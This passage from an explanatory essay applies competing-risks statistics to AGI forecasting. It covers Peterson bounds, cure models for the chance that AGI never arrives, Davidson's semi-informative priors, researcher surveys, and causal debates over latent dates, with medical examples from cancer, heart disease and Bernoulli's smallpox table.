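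They tried the method on 167 men in a trial of prostate cancer treatments who had died of cardiovascular causes. A heart attack killed 113 of them, and a pulmonary embolism or stroke killed the other 54 first. They wanted the net distribution of death from a heart attack. At 51 months, the Peterson bounds put the net chance of having avoided a fatal heart attack between 17.4% and 43.1%. Keeping ρ between one half and two narrowed the range to 25.7% to 35.8%, and assuming independence gave 31.0%.

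The hard part is defending the range. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the known risk factors of patients who left a study with those of patients who stayed. An AGI forecaster has to argue instead from how catastrophes come about. If the main danger is a war over a nearly finished AGI project, ρ could plausibly be 10, which means an average wait of 3.3 years after a catastrophe. The chance of no AGI by year 50 would then be 14.1%, well outside the narrower limits.

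### Cancer and heart disease in the United States

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971. Thirty years later, many people thought the war had failed, because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was almost the same as in the early 1970s. Meanwhile, the death rate from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) asked whether progress against cardiovascular disease had hidden progress against cancer. People saved by better heart treatment can later die of cancer, and they may be unusually prone to it, since smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases.

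A 2004 draft by Honoré and Lleras-Muney illustrates the Peterson bounds with a simple case. If 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer, the net chance of surviving to 60, meaning the chance if cancer were the only cause of death, is between 75% and 90%. The bounds they calculated from actual death rates for 1970 and 2000 were too wide to show whether net survival from cancer had improved or worsened.

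They therefore also assumed that, between the two years, everyone's latent time until death from cancer was multiplied by one factor and everyone's latent time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. A factor of 1.10 for cancer means that the time until death from cancer grew by 10%. They assumed that nothing else changed, but let the two times depend on each other in any way. For each pair of factors, a computer checked whether any joint distribution of the two times could reproduce the deaths in both years.

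In the draft, the estimated increase from 1970 to 2000 was about 6% for white men and 9% for white women assuming independence, and about 10% and 20% without that assumption. The estimates for cardiovascular disease changed much less. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that it was the largest cause of death, so other causes hid relatively few of its latent dates. *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2006) gives separate figures that leave out lung cancer, which depends mainly on smoking.

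| Increase in time until death from cancer, 1970–2000, without lung cancer | Assuming independence | Without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 7.5–7.6% | 23.6–24.9% |
| White women | 33.4–34.6% | 45.5–45.8% |
| Black men | 9.1–9.3% | 11.8–11.9% |
| Black women | 23.9–25.0% | 30.8–31.9% |

The gain for white men is about 19% in the supplement's text but 24–25% in its table, so its exact size is uncertain. Dropping the independence assumption also does not always raise the estimate. For white men between 1970 and 1990, it lowered the estimated gain from about 13% to about 4%.

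Dropping the assumption of independence changed the estimate of progress in the war on cancer from little to substantial. But that result depends on another assumption, that the time until death from each disease was multiplied by a common factor. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept this assumption for cancer and dropped it for cardiovascular disease, the cancer factor for white men could be anything from 0.65 to 2.12, so their time until death from cancer might have shrunk by about a third or more than doubled. Of the twelve ranges they calculated for different groups and periods, only the one for white women from 1970 to 2000 excluded the possibility of no progress, and its lower end was 1.002.

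The method also needs two large records to compare. Each year's record had about 40 million observations for white men alone. A forecaster of AGI has no earlier or later set of histories to provide the comparison that the 1970 record did.

### Recent work

Statisticians are still looking for useful conclusions that require no assumption about dependence. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, calculate the Peterson bounds separately for people with different characteristics, such as age. They then find which effects of those characteristics would keep the predicted probabilities within the bounds for everyone at once. Combining many loose restrictions can give fairly tight limits on an effect, but it needs many cases that differ from one another and a formula that links the characteristics to the probabilities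 at the chosen date.

Komiyama and Matsuda apply the same idea to comparisons between forecasting models in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (October 2026). They calculate how much better or worse one model could be than another under every account that fits the data. In their three applications, the observations on their own supported the standard ranking of the models only for early mortgage repayment, where competing events had hidden few of the dates.

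Even assuming a form of dependence can leave an interval of possible answers. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, study models in which a single shock can cause both events at once. If the record counts these ties as one of the two events, it determines that event's net distribution but not the other's. With the crude probabilities of the running example and ties recorded as AGI, AGI's net hazard would be 0.03, and catastrophe's could be anything from 0.01 to 0.04. With ties recorded as catastrophes, catastrophe's net hazard would be 0.01, and AGI's could be anything from 0.03 to 0.04.

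## Can any record show that AGI was impossible rather than preempted?

When a catastrophe came first, the record cannot show whether AGI could have arrived, or when. At the late extreme of the Peterson bounds, AGI would never have arrived in any of these histories, even without the catastrophe. The never-share is the probability that AGI's latent date is "never".

### Four ways for AGI to be absent

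A history may lack AGI for any of four reasons. AGI may be impossible, so that no amount of undisturbed research would produce it. It may still be coming, on a date that nothing has blocked. A catastrophe may have preempted it. Or AGI may be possible, but undisturbed research would never reach it because effort slowly dwindles or people keep following approaches that lead nowhere.

Even without a catastrophe, AGI could be possible to build in every year and still never arrive. Suppose its hazard in that case starts at 3% a year and halves every decade as interest fades. Over all future time the hazard adds up to 0.03 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.433, so the probability that AGI never arrives is exp(−0.433), or about 65%.

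Before a catastrophe, an observer cannot tell whether AGI is on its way or will never arrive. After one, she cannot tell whether the catastrophe preempted AGI or AGI would never have arrived anyway. The latent date is "never" both when AGI is impossible and when it is possible but research would never reach it. The never-share counts both cases, so it is an upper limit on the probability that AGI is impossible.

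### A never-share anywhere from 0 to 25%

The Peterson bounds apply at each date t. As t goes to infinity, they become bounds on the never-share. The lower bound is the share of histories in which neither event ever happens, and the upper bound adds the share in which catastrophe comes first. In the running example, AGI comes first in 75% of histories and catastrophe in the other 25%, so the never-share can be anything from 0 to 25%.

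Accounts with ordinary hazards cover the whole range. In each row of the next table, AGI would arrive at some date in some histories and never in the rest. Within each of these two kinds of history, the hazards are constant and the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent.

| Never-share | AGI hazard where AGI would arrive | Catastrophe hazard where AGI would arrive | Catastrophe hazard where AGI would never arrive | Net chance of AGI within 100 years |
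|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 1.00% | – | 95.0% |
| 10% | 3.33% | 0.67% | 4.00% | 86.8% |
| 20% | 3.75% | 0.25% | 4.00% | 78.1% |
| 25% | 4.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% | 73.6% |

In the 10% row, the hazard of a first event is 4% a year whether AGI is possible or impossible, so the histories where neither event has happened yet always divide 90 to 10. Across those histories, the AGI hazard is 0.9 × 3.33%, or 3%, and the catastrophe hazard is 0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1%. The other rows work the same way, and all four give exactly the same crude probabilities at every date.

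In the 10% row, catastrophes are six times as frequent where AGI would never arrive as where it would. Any account of this record with a never-share above zero must include some dependence between catastrophe and whether AGI would ever arrive, because the only account that treats them as independent has a never-share of zero. Weak institutions might create such a dependence by both keeping a civilisation from building AGI and making it more likely to destroy itself.

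A forecaster who gives both crude probabilities and a never-share may not realise that these estimates constrain each other. If she accepts the running example and a never-share of 10%, then AGI would never have arrived in 10 of the 25 points of probability that go to catastrophe, or 40% of them. If she puts the never-share at 30%, she contradicts herself, because that leaves at most 70% for AGI coming first and the example requires 75%.

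If a law of nature made AGI impossible, it would do so on every planet, so a single arrival anywhere would refute it. AGI arrived on 750,000 of the million planets used earlier to stand in for unlimited data, so any planets with a latent date of "never" must owe it to something local, such as scarce resources or lost interest. For our one history, a 10% chance that AGI is impossible expresses uncertainty about a single fact rather than a share of planets, though the arithmetic is the same.

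### What a flat curve can hide

Medical statisticians have dealt with "never" since the 1940s, because some patients recover completely and will never relapse or die of their disease. Models that allow for such patients are called cure models, and the share of patients who will never have the event is the cured fraction. The most common version treats the population as a mixture of two groups. If π is the never-share, and U(t) is the chance that AGI arrives after t given that it arrives at some date, then

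P(A > t) = π + (1 − π)U(t).

U(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the curve falls and then levels off at π.

It is hard to know when the curve has levelled off for good. Maller and Zhou showed in the 1990s that the data determine the cured fraction only if follow-up is sufficient, meaning that researchers watch some cases past the latest date at which a susceptible case would have the event. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that without sufficient follow-up, nothing observable distinguishes a cured case from one that would have had the event after follow-up ends.

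Even without catastrophes, a flat curve can be badly misleading. Suppose AGI arrives at a rate of 20% a year on half of all planets and at 0.01% a year on the other half, where it takes 10,000 years on average. The share of planets without AGI falls to 50.0% by year 30 and to 49.7% by year 60. In a sample of 100 planets, there is about a three-in-four chance that AGI arrives on none of them between years 30 and 60. An analyst would see a flat curve and conclude that AGI is out of reach on half the planets, when it would eventually arrive on all of them.

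Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) say in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time* that short follow-up often makes the cured fraction look too large, as it does here. Errors in other estimates can go either way. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two stages of follow-up. Early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed substantially from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

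Doctors can often defend the assumption of sufficient follow-up from what they know about a disease. The tutorial's main example is a trial in acute myeloid leukaemia with more than seven years of follow-up. No patient had an event in the last year or more, and the long plateau in the survival curve fits the usual clinical view that patients who survive five years are cured. When the tutorial cuts the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling. For AGI, nobody knows of an equivalent of the five-year mark, a date by which it would have arrived if it were going to.

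Formal tests of follow-up do not remove the need for such knowledge. Maller and Zhou's tests check for a long gap between the last event and the end of observation, which the invented planets would have. Silva-Resende and colleagues compare the final height of the observed curve with the plateau that a fitted formula predicts, but their result holds only if the formula is correct, including for dates nobody has observed.

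Even endless observation would let us determine only the never-share, not how much of it comes from impossibility and how much from dwindling effort. In some cure models, every case's hazard falls so fast that some cases never have the event, and there is no separate cured group. The example in which AGI's hazard halves every decade is of this type, and its curve levels off at 65%. A population in which AGI is impossible for 65% and the rest follow a suitable U(t) would give the same curve.

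### Cure from one risk while another remains

A civilisation that could never build AGI could still suffer a catastrophe. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, reviews 26 papers that combine cured cases with competing risks, and separates two meanings of cure. In 18 of the papers, a cured case is immune to every event, which here would mean a civilisation that never builds AGI and never suffers a catastrophe. In the other eight, a cured case is immune only to the event of interest and can still have the competing one. This second meaning fits the question about AGI.

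The earliest of those eight dates from 1984. Greenhouse and Wolfe considered patients who could die of a disease or of something else, and supposed that treatment cured some of them of the disease. Sanyal sets out the assumptions that made their model work. Once we know whether a patient is cured, the latent dates of the two kinds of death are independent, and death from other causes follows the same pattern in cured and uncured patients. Translated to AGI, this gives

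P(A > a and C > c) = [π + (1 − π)U(a)] × P(C > c).

The right-hand side is a product of one factor for AGI and one for catastrophe, so the two dates are independent overall. Independence makes AGI's cause-specific hazard equal to its net hazard, so the never-share can be calculated from the record as exp(−∫α), with the integral taken over all future time.

Under these assumptions, the recorded hazard of AGI would fall over time if AGI were impossible in some histories. Suppose AGI is impossible in 10% of histories and has a constant hazard of 3.33% a year in the rest. As AGI arrives in the histories where it can, those where it can't make up a growing share of the ones still open, so the hazard among open histories falls from 3% a year at the start to 2.1% after 50 years and 0.8% after a century. In the running example the hazard stays at 3% forever, so an analyst who adopted Greenhouse and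 Wolfe's assumptions would report a never-share of zero. The true figure could still be 25%, because catastrophes might strike more often where AGI is impossible, which the assumptions rule out.

A 2010 paper by Basu and Tiwari relaxed the assumption that cured and uncured patients face the same hazard of death from other causes. It used Bayesian methods to compare versions in which the hazards were equal, ordered or unrestricted. This is the right generalisation for AGI, but the comparison depends on the shapes that an analyst allows the hazards to take. Without limits on those shapes, a model in which the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent fits as well as any other, by Tsiatis's theorem.

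In another of the reviewed papers, Li and colleagues (2007) allow for patients dropping out of a study for reasons connected with their prognosis. They estimate the cured fraction as the level at which the survival curve flattens. To draw the curve, they first have to choose a copula, a function that specifies how the event date and the dropout date depend on each other. Sanyal notes that the data could not have identified this dependence.

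Catastrophes also make sufficient follow-up hard to achieve because they end observation early. With the hazards of the running example, only about 335 of a million planets would still be under observation after 200 years, and the last would drop out after roughly 350. If AGI would have taken 10,000 years on some planets, even a million records would hardly distinguish those planets from ones where AGI was impossible.

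### What a catastrophe adds to the evidence

In a single history, a catastrophe has just ended AI research for good. Beforehand, a forecaster gave a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. She also thought that if AGI was possible, there was a 40% chance it would still be absent at the date of the catastrophe. If the undisturbed hazard of AGI arriving is 3% a year, that 40% corresponds to a catastrophe about 30 years from now. It includes the histories in which AGI was possible but research would never have reached it, even without a catastrophe.

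She needs one more judgement, which is how likely a catastrophe at that date was in each kind of world. Let c₁ be its probability where AGI is impossible and c₂ its probability where AGI is possible but still absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI was impossible is now

0.1c₁ / (0.1c₁ + 0.9 × 0.4 × c₂).

Only the ratio of c₁ to c₂ matters. If they are equal, the probability that AGI was impossible is 0.1/0.46, or 22%. If the catastrophe was three times as likely where AGI is possible, the probability is 8%, below the 10% she started with. If the catastrophe was three times as likely where AGI is impossible, the probability is 45%.

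If catastrophes have always been equally likely whether or not AGI is possible, the rise from 10% to 22% comes entirely from the 30 years without AGI, which are more likely if AGI is impossible. The same forecaster would also be at 22% if she had reached that date with no catastrophe and no AGI. A catastrophe moves her away from 22% only if she assumes that its probability depends on whether AGI is possible.

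| Chance that possible AGI is still absent | Catastrophe three times as likely where AGI is possible | Equally likely | Three times as likely where AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (about year 5) | 4% | 11% | 28% |
| 40% (about year 30) | 8% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% (about year 100) | 43% | 69% | 87% |

Catastrophe could be likelier where AGI is possible or where it is impossible. If states go to war over AGI projects that are close to success, catastrophe is likelier where AGI is possible. If AI research keeps failing and this leads governments to fund engineered pathogens instead, catastrophe may be likelier where AGI is impossible. To measure the ratio of the two probabilities, a researcher would need a collection of worlds that ended in catastrophe and would have to know in which of them AGI had been impossible, which is what she is trying to find out.

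The 40% rests on a similar unstated assumption. It is the probability that AGI, if possible, has not arrived by the date of this catastrophe, and a war over a nearly finished AGI project necessarily happens before AGI arrives. If such wars raise the figure to 80%, and the catastrophe was equally likely whether or not AGI was possible, the probability that AGI was impossible is only 12%.

### Davidson's 10%

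The starting probability of 10% has a precedent. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked what someone should expect if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956. This person knows only how much time, labour and computing power went into the field, and that AGI had not arrived by 2020.

In the simplest version, each calendar year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson's central choice for the first year is a 1/300 chance. After n failed years, his estimate for the next one drops to 1/(300 + n), because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. He does not account for catastrophes, and he points out that such a model implies AGI will eventually arrive if research inputs keep growing without limit. He therefore assigns a probability to AGI being impossible, 10%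 in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one.

The weight on "impossible" grows with every year of failure, by the same rule as in the catastrophe example. If AGI is possible and its first-year chance is 1/300, the probability of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82%. A starting weight of 20% on "impossible" then rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%. Davidson repeated the calculation for other first-year chances.

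| Chance of AGI in the first year | "Impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy ends up the most convinced that it is impossible. In the last column, she gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability than someone who began at 1/100. Davidson found these large updates implausible and took them as a strong reason to reject first-year chances above 1/20. That is reasonable, but it means that his conclusion about impossibility partly reflects his own judgement of what it should be.

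Davidson's 10% on "impossible" also covers AGI that is possible but extremely late. He gave some weight to the view that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of effort would have a negligible chance of completing them, and he allowed for this by raising the weight on "impossible". A flat survival curve also fails to distinguish impossible AGI from extremely late AGI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists the probability assigned to AGI being impossible among three extensions that mostly have little effect on Davidson's results. Its effect is small for a forecast for 2036, where his central estimate was 8%. It matters more over longer periods because it caps the probability that AGI ever arrives. Epoch AI notes that Davidson thought the near-term probabilities were too high, since the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI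 and the method ignores such evidence. The more capable systems of 2026 have weakened that objection.

### What researchers say about "never"

Few surveys ask about the never-share, and their answers are hard to convert into a probability. In the Cybernews survey, four of the 103 respondents said that nobody can build AGI. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the field, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%. It isn't clear that they were. According to Playtech, nearly 44% came from Europe, and they worked in fields as different as alignment, machine-learning methods and planning.

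The 3.9% also counts people rather than measuring probability, and a larger sample would not fix that. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% or even a 40% chance that AGI is impossible would not choose "cannot be built". If everyone in the field agreed with Davidson's central weight, the survey would have found no one who said "never".

Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, with the rest neutral. Those who disagreed did not necessarily think AGI impossible. They could also have rejected "inevitably" because they thought people might choose not to build it or because they expected a catastrophe first, and the question gave no time horizon. Other surveys measure doubts about a method. The Decoder reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of language models as a route to AGI, in an article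 on a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that had surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Someone who expects language models to fail may still expect another approach to work.

The AI Impacts surveys ask for dates, and the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening gives little information about the chance that it never happens. If the chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people reaches 50% in 2042, the remaining 50% could all fall later in the 2040s, or it could all be "never". For the latest survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal it sampled. The previous round, *Thousands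 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), conditioned its forecasts on science continuing undisrupted, so the dates are at least meant to exclude the effect of catastrophes.

### Evidence that does not come from the first event

The date and type of the first event don't show whether AGI was possible, but a forecaster usually knows more than that. The main theoretical argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain, a physical system that already does human intellectual work. If a machine can reproduce the workings that matter, AGI is possible in principle. To show otherwise, someone would have to identify something that brains do and no buildable machine could. Davidson also concludes that AGI seems feasible in principle, but still gives some weight to its being impossible.

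The argument is weaker for stricter definitions. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The existence of brains does not show that people could ever build software that meets this cost limit. A civilisation might know how to build software that matches humans but never be able to run it cheaply enough, and its latent date under this definition would then be "never".

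Partial progress toward AGI is also evidence, and the same Bayesian rule applies. Suppose the research results seen before the catastrophe were five times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is not. The forecaster who gave a 22% probability that AGI is impossible would then lower it to about 5%. The figure of five is a judgement, like the ratio for catastrophes, but she has much more to base it on, because she can check whether machines now have the abilities people once thought machines could never have.

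AI progress has often outrun expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel predicted the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is good evidence that the experts were too pessimistic about the pace, but weaker evidence against AGI being impossible, because a field can advance quickly towards a barrier it will never cross. Many of those who expect AGI think current progress could stall without a fundamental breakthrough, since 52.4% of respondents in the Cybernews survey thought AGI still needs one.

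Only the arrival of AGI would remove all doubt about whether it is possible. Years without AGI can make impossibility more probable but never certain, because a later arrival always remains conceivable. A catastrophe that ends the research also ends the supply of partial results, leaving forecasters with only what was learned before it.

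## Is there a fact about when AGI would have arrived?

Every calculation so far has assigned each history a date for AGI, or "never", even where a catastrophe ended the research first. Some statisticians think such dates are meaningless and nobody should try to estimate them. Others, including many economists, need them to predict what happens when a risk disappears.

### The case against latent dates

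The classic objection came from Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and colleagues (1978) in *Biometrics*. They criticised latent times for resting on unwarranted assumptions, for not being identifiable and for lacking a physical interpretation. If the last criticism is right, there is no date of AGI's arrival to find, whereas a date that was only unidentifiable could still exist.

*Competing risks as a multi-state model* (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, 2002) distinguishes losing track of a patient from a patient's death by another cause. If a patient emigrates during a study of heart deaths, the researchers lose track of her, but she will still die on some date. If she dies of cancer instead, she never has a fatal heart attack. A catastrophe that ends AI research resembles the cancer death. An AGI that was built on a date missing from the archives would resemble the emigrant's death.

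Prentice and colleagues proposed working with cause-specific hazards, which data can determine. Andersen and colleagues draw this as a diagram, with arrows from a box for people still alive to a separate box for each cause of death. They followed 5,983 Danish patients who had left hospital alive after a heart attack, of whom 1,659 died during two to four years of follow-up. With every ten years of age, the hazard of sudden cardiovascular death rose by 56% and the hazard of other cardiovascular death by 113%. Neither figure depends on when a patient who died of cancer would have had another heart attack. For AGI, the diagram starts from a box for histories where neither AGI nor catastrophe has happened, with a hazard of 0.03 on the arrow to AGI and 0.01 on the arrow to catastrophe. It gives no AGI date for a history that reaches the catastrophe box.

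Andersen and Keiding (2012), in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, turned this attitude into three principles for checking whether a quantity means anything in practice. A 2010 blog post about their draft, with the same title, lists them: do not condition on the future, do not treat people as at risk after they have died, and "Stick to this world." Latent times violate the last principle because any statement about survival without the other risks needs untestable assumptions.

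The principle about the dead applies to AGI too. One common method calculates AGI's rate among all histories without AGI, including those that a catastrophe has closed. In the running example, that rate falls from 3% a year today to 1.2% in year 50 because closed histories make up a growing share of the denominator. A reader might mistake this fall for a sign that AGI was getting harder to build.

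Forecasters who follow these principles can still identify what they disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both put AGI's hazard at 3% a year, but one puts catastrophe's at 1% and the other at 3%. Their crude probabilities of AGI by year 50 are 64.8% and 47.5%, which could be mistaken for a disagreement about AI. Comparing their cause-specific hazards shows that they disagree only about catastrophe, and neither has to say what would have happened after one.

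Most applied work now follows the critics, at least in its choice of model. *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) describes the approach based on the first date and its type as more common. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026) reports that several authors recommend estimating only observable quantities, often while assuming independent events for convenience. That assumption fits poorly with the recommendation, because independence is usually a claim about the latent times. It is harmless as a calculating device, as in Tsiatis's invented dates, as long as nobody reports the results as net probabilities.

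### Questions that need the dates

In 1989, James Heckman and Bo Honoré proved a theorem that gives assumptions under which the latent dates are identifiable. Economists who follow them usually want to know what would happen if a risk changed. Honoré and Lleras-Muney, for example, asked whether fewer heart deaths had hidden progress against cancer. Cancer's cause-specific hazard is not enough to answer that by itself, because it applies to people who are still alive, and better heart treatment changes who those people are.

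A trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer raises the same difficulty. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, compared 125 men on a high dose with 127 on placebo. Prostate cancer killed 26 men in the oestrogen group and 35 in the placebo group, while other causes killed 63 and 54 respectively. Oestrogen may have slowed the cancer or killed some men before the cancer could. Young and colleagues point out that a drug that instantly killed every patient through heart disease would reduce prostate cancer deaths to zero.

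The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose a government considers a crash programme that would raise AGI's hazard from 3% to 4% a year, but would also make rival states feel threatened and so raise catastrophe's hazard from 1% to 2%. The crude probability of AGI by year 50 would fall slightly, from 64.8% to 63.3%, even though the programme brings AGI closer in every open history. The two hazards explain the fall, but we cannot tell from them how much sooner AGI would arrive if the programme went ahead and something kept the peace.

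Lindqvist gives an engineering example in which the latent date is the quantity of interest. Mechanics often replace a part before it fails, so the maintenance record doesn't show when it would have failed, which engineers need to know to decide how often to replace parts. Lindqvist argues, against Prentice and colleagues, that it often makes sense to use one's information and prior beliefs to model more than the data can reveal. Unlike in most medical examples, the engineers can leave some parts in place and wait for them to fail, so they know exactly what removing the competing event means.

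### The net probability as the result of an intervention

Young and colleagues define the net probability as the "risk under elimination of competing events", or the risk if an intervention prevented all of them. The crude probability is the risk when nobody intervenes. Whether a record is complete depends on which of the two a researcher wants. A man who has died of heart disease will never die of prostate cancer, so his record is complete for the crude probability. It is incomplete for the net probability because it doesn't show whether he would have died of prostate cancer if he had not died of heart disease. Similarly, if a catastrophe happens in 2050 before AGI arrives, the record is complete for someone asking whether AGI comes first, but incomplete for someone asking when AGI would have arrived without the catastrophe.

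Young and colleagues list three conditions under which a researcher can calculate the net probability from observations.

- *Exchangeability*: among histories with the same measured past, those that a catastrophe closes must have had the same prospects for AGI as those that stay open. Wars over nearly finished AGI projects would violate this condition, unless the measured past included how close each project was.
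- *Positivity*: for every kind of past that occurs, some histories must stay open. If every project that came within a year of success provoked a war, no open history would show what happens next.
- *Consistency*: histories that stay open of their own accord must develop as they would have done under the intervention.

Data cannot confirm that the conditions hold. Young and colleagues consider consistency especially problematic when nobody has specified how to eliminate the other causes of death. They mention a milder case, studies of infections that patients catch in hospital. Going home is a competing event in these studies. A hospital could keep some patients in for longer, but it could not realistically keep everyone, including those who had recovered.

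The early critics Prentice and colleagues already held that estimating failure rates after removing a cause is "not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified". They thought sensible extrapolation is sometimes possible once a mechanism has been specified. The causal school agrees with them on this point.

### Three ways to avoid one war

If a nuclear war ended AI research in 2050, the phrase "had there been no nuclear war" could describe at least three different worlds.

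In one possible world, an officer recognises a false alarm in 2050 and does not pass it on. Nothing else changes, so rival states keep racing, and one of them builds AGI in 2051. In another, the nuclear powers signed a disarmament treaty in 2035. Inspectors monitor large data centres as well as missile silos, military funding for AI disappears, and AGI arrives in 2071. In the third, one state became so dominant in the 2030s that no rival dared to fight it. It gained that position by spending enormous sums on AI, and its researchers build AGI in 2047.

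These dates are 24 years apart, and only the false alarm matches the 2051 world of the opening example. The 2047 date cannot be a latent time as defined there, because it falls before the war that supposedly hid it. The definition assumes that history runs unchanged until the catastrophe, but disarmament and dominance change history years earlier.

How catastrophe is prevented also affects the probabilities. Suppose that each method prevents all catastrophes from today on, and that the hazard rate for AGI's arrival is then constant but differs between methods.

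| How the world avoids catastrophe | AGI's yearly hazard | AGI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, with research unchanged | 3% | 77.7% |
| Disarmament, with slower research | 1.5% | 52.8% |
| One dominant state, with faster research | 5% | 91.8% |

The Peterson bounds for the running example put the chance of AGI within 50 years between 64.8% and 86.5%. Disarmament and dominance both fall outside this range. The bounds are still correct, but they apply only to ways of removing catastrophe that leave open histories unchanged. A treaty signed today would also slow research in histories where no war would have happened. Outcomes in those histories without the treaty therefore don't show what would happen with it, and consistency fails.

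The net probability requires a world where no catastrophe ever ends the research. Someone might choose the world with the false alarm because it differs least from the real one, but the careful officer there prevents only one war. If the hazards of the running example continue after 2050, there is still a 25% chance that some other catastrophe comes before AGI. The world with the false alarm also does not help a government that wants to know whether a treaty would delay AGI.

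The same ambiguity arises in clinical trials, where researchers have begun to specify which hypothetical world they mean. *Inference for Cumulative Incidences and Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) considers events that interrupt a patient's treatment or hide its outcome, and defines two hypothetical scenarios. In one, such events happen to patients on the new drug only if they would also have happened on placebo. In the other, they never happen to anyone. Applied to the crash programme, the first scenario keeps the hazard of catastrophe at the 1% it would have been without the programme, and the probability that AGI comes first within 50 years is 73.4%. The second removes catastrophes, and the probability rises to 86.5%. Both figures assume that AGI and catastrophe have no common cause, and the trial method makes a similar assumption.

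An analyst need not remove the competing event completely. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint in the presence of competing events* (2026) replaces the competing events with an outside process that the analyst specifies. This process must be unrelated to the event of interest among cases with the same starting characteristics. If the specified process halves catastrophe's hazard in the running example and leaves AGI's at 3%, the probability of AGI coming first by year 50 rises from 64.8% to 70.8%. Andersen and colleagues, who criticize latent times, allow similar calculations as sensitivity checks, such as halving cardiovascular mortality between the ages of 40 and 60 while holding the other death rates constant. They deny that the data alone could justify holding those rates constant.

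### Smallpox, which people did remove

Daniel Bernoulli presented his calculation to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris on 30 April 1760. According to *Smallpox and the double decrement table* (2012), it contained the first life table to separate deaths from two kinds of cause. Bernoulli wanted to promote inoculation, in which a doctor gave a healthy person material from a smallpox pustule. This usually caused a mild infection followed by lifelong immunity, but sometimes killed.

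*An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints Bernoulli's memoir in English with a modern introduction. Bernoulli found that without smallpox, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. The median age at death would rise much more, from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months.

He then asked what would change if inoculation itself killed some people. If it killed one newborn in 200, which he considered a very pessimistic figure, the average life would be 29 years 7 months, so the means of preventing smallpox changed the result by only about two months. On his figures, inoculation would have had to kill more than 10% of newborns before it shortened the average life. Inoculation changes little else about a child's life, but a disarmament treaty changes a great deal about AI research.

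Bernoulli's result also depended on his assumption that other diseases would kill the spared children at the usual rate. He wrote that this was "undoubtedly" so and gave no reason. But in arguing for inoculation, he said he thought that deaths from smallpox depended less on the patient's constitution than on how malignant the epidemic was, because some epidemics killed more than a third of the people they attacked and others only one in 40. If he was right, the victims were not especially frail, though he admitted that the patient's constitution might explain a small part of the danger.

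Bernoulli's estimate depends heavily on this assumption. His totals imply that 1,300 newborns would live a combined 4,101 more years without smallpox. Smallpox killed about 100 of the 1,300, so he was in effect assuming that each spared child would live about 40 more years. If those children had been frail and had lived only another 20 years on average, the gain in average life would have been about a year and a half, roughly half his figure.

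Inoculation later became widespread, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1979. Even eradication did not test Bernoulli's figure, because food, sanitation and the rest of medicine had changed as well. A proper test would have required doctors in his own time to divide newborns into two groups by lot and inoculate only one group. It would have measured how much inoculation lengthened the average life, but not when a particular victim of smallpox would otherwise have died.

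### What specifying the means settles

The critics have shown that "when would AGI have arrived without the catastrophe?" has no single answer until someone states how the world avoids the catastrophe. Young and colleagues show how to give the question a meaning, and what a forecaster must believe to calculate an answer from the record. For example, it is reasonably definite to specify a world where an officer dismisses the false alarm of 2050 and luck prevents every later catastrophe. But nobody can observe that world, and people who live through the war have only the history in which the officer passed the alarm on.

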